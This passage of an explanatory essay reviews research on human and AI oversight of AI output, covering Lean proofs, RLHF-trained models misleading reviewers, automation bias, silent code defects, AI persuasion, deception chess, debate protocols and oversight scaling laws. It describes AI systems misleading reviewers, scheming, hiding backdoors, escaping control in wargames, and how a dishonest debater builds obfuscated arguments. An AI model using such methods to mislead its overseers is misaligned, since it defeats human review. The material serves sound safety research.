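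The company can make the agent responsible for avoiding programs about which a checker has to answer "don't know". It can accept only plans written in a simple form that the checker handles well, or require the agent to attach a proof that its plan has some property. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare finding true statements about a program with checking statements already supplied. They prove a form of Rice's theorem that covers both, and also make precise the common belief that finding is harder. An agent that supplies the statements therefore does the harder part, though the checker still can't be perfect.

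For the network plan, a more serious obstacle than the theorem is that the company has no precise definition of harm to give the checker. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that one was available. Even if the company had one, the checker would also need an accurate description of everything the plan might affect, and that would still be a bigger problem than the theorem.

### Machine-checked proof

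Mathematicians can now check a proof even if they neither understand nor trust its author. They can write the theorem and its proof in the formal language of a proof assistant, such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. Human readers, unlike the kernel, can get tired or be impressed, and they accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map) for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890.

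Suppose a company publishes 700 mathematical manuscripts by one of its AI models, and half of them come with proofs checked by the program Lean. Mathematicians can confirm those theorems without following the model's reasoning, as long as they check that each formal statement means what the manuscript claims. A slightly wrong definition can turn a famous problem into an easy one. The other 350 manuscripts may contain errors, so somebody has to read them. At 12 hours per manuscript, the time that four NeurIPS reviews take, that is 4,200 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Careful checking of new mathematics may well take longer.

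Lean proofs are the best counterexample to a sweeping version of Yudkowsky's argument. A system can use ideas that no human has had, and may even want to deceive its readers, but people can still be nearly certain that its theorem is true because the theorem's statement is a complete specification.

The company could try the same with the network plan. It might require a proof that each file has at least one tested backup throughout the plan. The agent's 140 steps would have no valid proof, because step 87 comes before step 112, so the agent would have to change the order. But the proof would apply to a formal description of the network, and if that description left out the payroll script, a plan that broke the script could still have a valid proof. A slide in the University of Waterloo's *W13 Review* warns students of program verification, "You can only verify what you have specified." The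 same slide quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth on some of his own code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

An older objection comes from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979). In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, they argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, explain it to one another and use it in their own work. They thought nobody would do that with the long and tedious proof that a program meets its specification. Proof assistants have answered much of this objection, because their kernels check such proofs automatically. But people still have to read the specification, and for a complicated program it can be about as long and as hard to get right as the program itself.

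### Research that people can only think about

Much of the interest in this dispute comes from a plan to have AI systems do alignment research while people check it. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score has improved. In 2026, Anthropic set up automated research of this kind on ten alignment failures, each with its own metric, including sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's stated belief instead of the truth. In "normal science", people judge experiments and how to interpret them, and can test an interpretation by making new predictions. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to think about the arguments, because they can't run an experiment in time.

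Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking experimental alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating physics and biology. He worries more about conceptual research, where experts disagree for decades. Some of the most important judgements about AI safety are at least partly conceptual, including whether a body of evidence shows that a new system is safe to use. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of checking everything else. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which methods help people find them.

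He also explains why a reviewer can be good at checking one author's work and bad at checking another's. Suppose a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob doesn't seem capable of inventing such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager may catch an employee's accidental bugs but miss ones the employee has hidden, so the manager also needs some reason to think the employee is honest. This partly answers Leike's argument from human research. Researchers who check a colleague's work usually know the colleague was trying to get it right, but they may not know this about an AI.

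Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more pessimistic than Carlsmith, even about systems that aren't trying to sabotage the research. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Training a system on people's verdicts about these tasks favours mistakes that people don't notice, as with the tidy-looking plans. A system may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human would make them. In one of their examples, a research agent gives a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

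A set of correct papers can also lead people to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that a new system is not scheming, meaning that it isn't secretly pursuing an objective of its own. To put invented numbers on this, suppose people begin by thinking scheming as likely as not, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, they reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 1,000. But suppose they all rely on the same assumption about how such systems work, there is a 10% chance that it is false, and the papers show nothing if it is. The chance of scheming is then

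0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%, which is roughly fifty times higher. A reviewer could check every paper separately, find no mistake in any of them, and still approve a system that is far more dangerous than she thinks.

Scientists have made shared mistakes before and usually corrected them in the end. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's special relativity led the field to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can rely on eventual correction, because people may start using a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. To measure how well reviewers judge, they suggest using tasks that experts find easy to judge and other people don't. Researchers can then give non-experts different kinds of help and compare their verdicts with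 the experts'.

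## How well do people judge AI output in experiments?

To measure how often reviewers catch faults, researchers need outputs whose faults they already know. They usually show people a mix of right and wrong AI outputs and count how many of the wrong ones people approve. Most of these experiments use ordinary errors, such as a wrong answer or a bug in a program. Errors are in one way easier to catch than dangers, because a reviewer looking for danger also has to foresee the output's effects. But volunteers have little to lose, and may read less carefully than someone whose own backups are at stake.

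### Training a model for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings, teaches them to mislead reviewers even when nobody intends it. The researchers trained two small models this way, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs.

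Reviewers then judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. For the reading questions, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For the programs, ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

The training barely improved the models' performance, but it made their mistakes much more convincing. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved, for tasks the model got wrong both before and after training.

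| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, feedback on similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general feedback on chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The catch rate therefore fell from 59% to about 35% in the top row, and from about 70% to 52% for programs. After the AI was trained on feedback about similar questions, 58.5% of all the reviewers' verdicts on the reading questions were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

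Less effort doesn't explain this result, since reviewers used the full three minutes for the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's. The trained model backed its wrong answers with invented statistics and contradicted itself less often. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so reviewers relied on a few tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewers wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

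For the programs, Wen and colleagues used a stand-in for human feedback. They had seen reviewers write two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the benchmark's two simplest tests. When they rewarded models for correctness instead, the models' mistakes misled reviewers far less often. Developers can therefore avoid much of the problem where they can measure correctness directly, but they need human reviewers least for those tasks.

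The passages were nearly 4,000 words long, too long to read properly in three minutes, so people with more time would probably catch more. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards. These catch rates are weak evidence of how well people judge current systems, but the experiment shows that ordinary training can lower the catch rate without anyone noticing. A developer who looked only at approval would have seen it rise by 6 to 14 percentage points and concluded that the models were getting better.

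### Trusting a model that is usually right

Reviewers can also miss mistakes because they expect the system to be right. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. If the agent's last fifty network plans were good, the reviewer may feel reassured by the backup test at step 112 and not notice that the old backups are already gone.

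In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they answered alone, discussed it with an OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of each person's four.

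Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%. If they had accepted its answer every time, they would have scored 75%. The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and people got 72 of these right. But they also rejected roughly 100 of its 576 right answers, so they lost more correct answers than they gained.

For safety, though, it also matters how many errors people catch. Someone who accepts every answer is right 75% of the time but catches no errors. The participants caught 72 of 192 errors, or 38%, but also rejected about 100 correct answers. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, they prevented more harm than they caused. The 38% may slightly overstate their skill, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so they could have been right just by believing it. In 40 others, they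 got the model to contradict itself or worked out the right answer from its replies.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This setup, which resembles a simple AI debate, didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference.

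In the second study, people read longer answers from a model and checked them online. One group also received the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after checking them, even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias is one explanation. Another is that a wrong answer can contain many true statements, and each one a person confirms makes the whole answer look more reliable.

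### When people and AI do better together

In an earlier experiment, published in 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on questions of factual knowledge, people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They suggest that people did well partly by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. The pattern doesn't prove this, since people may have talked longer about harder questions.

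An invented example shows how this strategy can work without anybody judging the model's arguments. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and has to guess between two options on the rest, while the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. The person alone scores 70%. If she uses her own answer when she knows it and the model's when she doesn't, the score is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85,

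or 85%, ten points better than the model. If the model improves to 98%, the same strategy scores 98.8%, and her contribution has shrunk to less than a point. She never catches a mistake on a question that she couldn't have answered herself.

Recchia and colleagues also summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, although the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Working together tended to worsen results when the task was making decisions and improve them when it was creating content. When people outperformed the AI, the combination usually did better than either alone, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

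Reviewers are at a disadvantage when the system is more capable than they are, at least in average accuracy. People who are better than a system at a task are presumably also better at telling when to overrule it. But most of these experiments measure how often the person and the system together get the right answer, and a company might accept lower average accuracy if its reviewers prevented a few disasters.

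### Code that looks fine

People have more to work with when they check an agent's program than when they check an answer to a quiz question, because they can read the code and run it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it had a silent defect (a fault that the automatic checks didn't detect). In the other two, the code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

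People readily dealt with the visible failures but missed most of the silent defects. In the first round they fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%). The researchers then showed them their results, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35 (51%). They did no more checking than before, but their checks were better targeted. The rate varied widely by task, from 8% for one defect to 75% for another.

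Participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements from 1 to 5. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect or failed to fix it, they gave a 4 or a 5. A company therefore can't rely on its reviewers to say when a task is beyond their ability. The time they took was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, though they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair.

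In the easiest task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with cancelled charges didn't necessarily reveal the fault. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund and noticing that the balance wasn't zero.

In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, people did more than run the required checks. But in 23 they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work, and in 5 they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In 35 tasks they produced evidence of the real defect. In 5 of these they didn't recognise what the evidence meant, and in another 4 they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

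People failed to fix most of the defects they missed because they didn't think of the right thing to test, so they never had evidence to interpret. Knowing more seems to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. None of the participants reviewed work in a field beyond human knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show whether expertise would still help there.

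A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the difference could easily be a fluke. Overall, people did about equally well before and after seeing a visible failure.

If the effect is real, it matters for reviewers who rarely see a fault. Four of the six programs each participant received were faulty, whereas the reviewer in the earlier example sees one dangerous plan in a hundred, so she has many more chances to relax. But she might also take her job more seriously. One participant, who felt the tasks were low stakes, said they would have checked more in a serious case.

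### Reviewing agents at work

At work, the person reviewing an agent is often also using it to get something done. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this makes careful review hard to sustain. An agent can ask for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they are approving (approval fatigue). It also produces plans, commands and reports faster than anyone can read them. The paper cites research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

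Asking for more approvals can therefore make review worse. If the company required its reviewer to approve each of the network plan's 140 steps separately, she would have 140 chances to stop it. But at step 87 she would see a request to delete some old backups, after 86 requests that were probably fine, and the new backups would not be tested for another 25 steps.

Mitchell and colleagues also expect reviewers to lose the skills they need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets for when it fails. A technician who hasn't moved a server in two years may no longer remember why anyone tests the new backups first. If developers train the next model on the approvals of tired or unpractised users, it may learn to produce work that such users approve.

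This position paper draws on other people's research, some of it preliminary, and doesn't measure how catch rates change over months of reviewing agents. Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to improve human review rather than arguing against it. They want developers to build in pauses at important moments and help people keep track of what an agent is doing. They want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and give them time to practise the work themselves.

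Some evidence suggests that people can help by making a few well-placed decisions. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out social science studies from the research question to the finished paper. In 100 runs, the agents did everything themselves. In another 100, people had to approve the research question, the method for separating cause from coincidence, and the decision to publish, while fixed computer code handled the data and calculations. Three experts who assessed the results found critical failures in 72% of the runs without these controls and 16% of the runs with them.

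The improvement was largest on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. Few published studies use these registers, so the model had probably learned little about them. This is encouraging for human review, since people seem to have helped most where the system was least reliable. It is weaker evidence about cases where a system knows more than its reviewers.

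The fixed code also prevented many mistakes, so the improvement wasn't due to the human decisions alone. The researchers varied the two separately in a further 80 runs, and the results suggest that each helps independently. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long people spent on their decisions or what they paid attention to. Even with the controls, many problems went undetected or unsolved. The experts didn't find the method for establishing cause and effect credible in 35% of the controlled runs, compared with 69% of the others.

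### Messages that change people's minds

If a reviewer asks the agent why it wants to delete the old backups, its answer may persuade her whether or not it is true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of these, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. They didn't know which kind of partner they had.

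The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

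The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. They mainly had more claims to offer, making about 37 per conversation that someone could in principle check, against 12 when the researchers slowed them down. This is unlike the influence Yudkowsky expects from advanced systems, which would work in ways people wouldn't understand.

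A company could use this result by limiting how much an agent may write to its reviewer. With that limit, the agent would probably still be about as persuasive as a champion debater, which a tired technician would find hard to resist. Knowing the subject helps a little, since the AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points with people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 with people who knew more.

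People were bad at noticing when they had heard something false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

The researchers also tested whether AI can get people to act. Professional canvassers and an AI system each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI system by about 21 pence.

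Most of these effects faded. Between five and ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a new round of donations after four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect. This fading does little to protect a reviewer, because an agent only has to persuade her until she approves the plan.

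However, changing someone's opinion of a policy or getting a few pence from a stranger is very different from persuading a technician to approve something dangerous. The participants had no duty to check what they heard. A reviewer knows that she is reading an AI system's message, can ask a colleague, and may have a rule against approving certain steps, whatever reason the AI gives. Researchers would have to test persuasion on people with these protections to find out how much the protections help.

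### Dishonest advisers

Reviewers outside the laboratory have sometimes caught deliberately harmful work, as when a software maintainer rejected malicious code. But none of the AI systems in the experiments above was trying to get something harmful past a reviewer. Two informal chess games came closer to testing this, with people playing dishonest AI systems. *Deception Chess* (2023), an online write-up by one of the players, describes the first. A fairly weak player faced a computer program and took advice from three stronger players, one who wanted him to win and two who secretly wanted him to lose.

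He won. He judged each suggested move and avoided positions that looked risky, instead of trying to work out who was lying. He said this was much easier than finding good moves himself, and that the advisers led him to moves he wouldn't otherwise have considered. This supports the claim that checking work is easier than producing it, at least when the advisers are only moderately better than the person they advise.

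But the player never worked out which adviser was honest. At the end he put a 70% chance on it being one of the liars. That liar had deliberately given good advice to win his trust and planned to betray him later, but the computer program played so badly that the game ended first. The player also refused the honest adviser's suggestion to give up material for a simpler, winning position, because it looked like a trap. At another point, a liar steered him away from what seemed the best move by inventing a danger to the queen. Later analysis showed that the danger was real and that the move would have been a serious mistake.

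In the second game, a newcomer to chess took advice from three much stronger players, two of them again liars, and lost. Running short of time, he followed a liar's advice to capture a rook, although the honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder. The advisers could hardly discuss more than the next move or two with him, so they fell back on general principles, which made it harder for the honest one to show why a move was good. Chess notation also confused the newcomer, and he could have lost even with three honest advisers. The organiser never held a third game, which might have separated the effect of the wider skill gap from the effects of haste and confusion.

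## Can AI assistance make human judgement good enough?

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, most of the programmers who missed a silent defect never thought of the right thing to test. A second AI system might have suggested the test, so that they only had to run it. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise systems more knowledgeable or capable than themselves. The simplest method is to let the reviewer chat with an assistant, as in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), and the most developed is debate.

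Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks the system that said the most useful true things, and one system's win is the other's loss. Developers would train the systems on many such debates, so that they learn to make winning arguments.

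Suppose the company has two AI systems debate its network plan. The defender argues that the plan is safe, and the critic argues that it isn't. The critic points out that step 87 deletes the old backups before step 112 tests the new ones. The defender replies that the second office keeps another copy. The critic then points to a log entry showing that this copy failed in March. The reviewer opens the log and sees that the critic is right, so she only has to read one line instead of searching all 140 steps for the danger.

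Debate may also help when there is no danger to find. If the critic is as capable as the defender and wins by exposing a danger, its failure to find one is some evidence that the plan is safe. This works only if true objections tend to beat false ones. Irving and colleagues state this as their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and say that only experiments can show where it holds.

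### From 1,000 steps to one

Suppose the defender supports the plan with a simulation of 1,000 small steps. Each describes how one command changes the network, and the last leaves every file safe. If the reviewer needs five minutes to check a step, checking them all takes 83 hours. In a debate, the two systems can narrow the dispute for her:

1. The defender describes the network as it would be after step 500.
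2. If the critic disputes this description, the fault must be in the first 500 steps. If it accepts the description, the fault must be in the last 500.
3. The defender describes the middle of that half, and the critic chooses again.

The disputed part shrinks from 1,000 steps to 500, then 250, and reaches a single step after ten halvings. The systems agree about the network before that step and disagree about it afterwards. The reviewer checks the step in five minutes. An argument of a million steps would take only twenty halvings.

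*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect. If a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, log *s* + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 bits for a million gates. A human judge would have to read more to understand what the systems disagree about.

### Perfect debaters

Irving and colleagues used the theory of computation to work out how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can handle. A judge who checks one system's answer can handle questions in NP, the class whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs. With debate, the same judge can handle every question in PSPACE. This class contains the questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

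One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Answering it directly could require examining an enormous number of possible games. But two perfect players can settle it by playing a single game, and the judge only has to check that they followed the rules and count the score.

The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that each tries to win. It also assumes that the judge is right about the statement that ends the debate, and that the debaters can't fake the facts they show her. They can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows her the coin. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to answer every question in PSPACE.

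### Faults that nobody can find

Debates between people showed a problem with assuming perfect play. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't say which step is wrong.

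For example, if the defender claims that 8,051 is prime, the critic can refute this by naming 83 as a factor. This is harder with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Mathematical tests show that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but not what they are. A dishonest defender can claim that it has none, then pick some number X and claim that there are no such factors below X and none above it. The critic knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. If the critic guesses which range to challenge, and the defender keeps halving that range in the same way, the debate will almost certainly end in a range that contains no factor, and the defender will win.

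The same can happen with the 1,000-step simulation. If one step is wrong and neither system can identify it, a critic that picks a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Somebody would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance. The reviewer could distrust any long argument that the critic calls faulty, but a dishonest critic can also claim that an honest argument has a fault somewhere.

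Barnes and Christiano also explain how to build such arguments. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues for that claim, then does the same with others. After ten claims, about five will be false if the answer is wrong and the claims are independent. The debater can use the false claims to support almost anything, and it doesn't need to know which ones they are.

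Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the factoring trick to fool judges in practice, because it looks unlike an honest argument. They worried more about the physics debates, where honest arguments, too, were long and could fail because of a few errors. Honest debaters also had difficulty because an expert may know an answer from long experience but be unable to break it down into steps that a layperson can check. They concluded that people may only be able to trust arguments that are short enough to search for errors, or robust enough to fail only if they contain many.

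### Giving odds instead of finding the fault

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the critic's task so that it no longer has to find the fault. They call the defender the prover and the critic the estimator. A simplified version of their debate goes like this:

1. The prover splits its claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each is true.
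3. The prover picks one and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. The systems repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains points if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it is wrong. The larger the error, the more points it gains or loses.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, and exactly one of them is false, but neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. If a person then judges that claim, nine times out of ten it is true and the prover gains 0.1 points. The tenth time it is false and the prover loses 0.9. On average, it gains

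0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Hiding the fault therefore does not help the prover. In an ordinary debate, where the critic has to choose the faulty claim, hiding the fault would work nine times out of ten.

An honest prover can earn a positive score if it can correctly answer every smaller question in its argument and the argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't greatly change the probability of the whole. If either condition fails, the method may reject a true argument. That mistake is a false alarm rather than a missed danger, because the estimator can still beat a dishonest prover.

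The theorem requires the estimator to have somewhat more computing power than the prover, by an amount that depends on the number of smaller claims in each round. The formula includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for *q* claims, which is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten. The prover therefore has to split each claim into only a few parts. An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made the main theorem incorrect. Three researchers, now among its authors, found and corrected the error.

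### Sturdy and fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a stable argument. Suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if most of the published papers about it are correct and support it, and a system counts two thirds of the papers as meeting both conditions. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers meet them, so the system must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2), or a quarter of those it relies on. A critic that checks one of the papers the system relies on, picked at random, has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a bad one, and checking ten raises the chance to about 94%.

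If the system instead relies on 50 papers out of 99, one bad paper would overturn its claim, and the critic may have to check all 50 to find it. In Li and colleagues' version of debate, the critic can win by showing that an argument is this fragile. They also prove that no method can do substantially better if all it can do with human judges is ask them questions and use their verdicts.

A single bad step ruins the 1,000-step simulation. Many arguments that a plan is safe are fragile in the same way, since one disastrous step makes a plan disastrous even if the other 139 are harmless. The ten halvings still work when the critic can locate the fault, but these methods offer little help when it can't.

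The company can sometimes change the plan so that the argument given to the reviewer doesn't depend on every detail being right. Keeping three separate backups takes more storage, but the claim that at least one will work can still be true even if the systems are wrong about two of them.

A guarantee that holds only on average may not cover the dangerous plans. In the earlier example, 100 of the agent's 10,000 plans were dangerous, so a debate could produce the right verdict on 99% of the plans and still be wrong about every dangerous one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee against a dishonest prover doesn't rule this out, because it holds on average over many questions. Li and colleagues prove that in their version of debate, honesty is the best strategy on every question, as long as the argument is stable and the judges are right.

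### Debates about hidden texts

Early experiments gave little evidence that debate helps. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes studies in which one or two rounds of debate didn't significantly improve people's answers to questions about long texts.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results. In its debates, two AI systems read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges couldn't read the story, but a tool confirmed which of the systems' quotations were genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single system that argues for the wrong answer half the time.

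| | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Making the debaters more persuasive made the AI judges more accurate, because the debaters became better at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. Making the consultants more persuasive made the judges less accurate. This is good evidence that persuasive skill can help the judge when the persuader has an opponent. But the judges could probably have answered most of the questions if they had been allowed to read the story, so they lacked information rather than ability. Genuine quotations also gave them firm evidence, which a reviewer of a novel plan may not have.

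Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine. They were also more accurate with debate than without help when the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't. When judges and debaters had the same information, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate.

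In some of these tests, a system could choose which answer to defend. When it faced an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting its wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting its right ones. In a safety review, this would mean that judges catch more dangerous plans but raise a few more false alarms, which is usually a good tradeoff.

### People as judges in 2026

A more recent experiment used debates on subjects that people knew little about, rather than hiding a text from them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people across five conditions. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each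 taking three turns of at most 100 words.

After reading a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, it didn't change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Debate seems to have helped, but people were still wrong about 42% of the time on two-option questions. The debate group also started from a lower score, which left it more room to improve. It improved by 16 points, but its final score was only about 9 points higher than the adviser group's.

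Combining people's verdicts helped more. When the researchers counted votes from small groups, giving confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. People's confidence was also a partial guide to whether they were right. Among those who judged debates alone or in discussion groups, verdicts given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but these were only 28% of all verdicts. A company could accept those verdicts and send the other 72% for further review, though it would have to expect a quarter of the verdicts it accepted to be wrong.

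AI judges are cheaper than people, but debate helped them less reliably. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Such a small model may be too weak to follow the arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions Irving and Askell's suggestion that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. If so, more capable debaters could be too hard for some judges to follow.

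### Larger gaps in ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a weaker AI system could successfully oversee a stronger one. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points below its opponent should win about 1 game in 11. For general ability, they used ratings based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers.

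They had language models play four games, fitted lines to the results, and used these to estimate success at a gap of 400 points.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
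| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge could score 50% by tossing a coin. The estimates also assume that developers bridge the capability gap in the best number of stages. In the first stage, people or trusted models oversee a slightly stronger system, which then oversees a stronger one, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, and the estimated success rates fall further as the gap grows.

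The game results were less discouraging than the table. In the main debate experiment, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate depends heavily on extending the fitted lines. More capable models were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they were no better at hiding them. The overseers were all language models from 2025 or earlier, and the attackers were following instructions to misbehave, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a person with good assistance would succeed today.

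### Training with a critic

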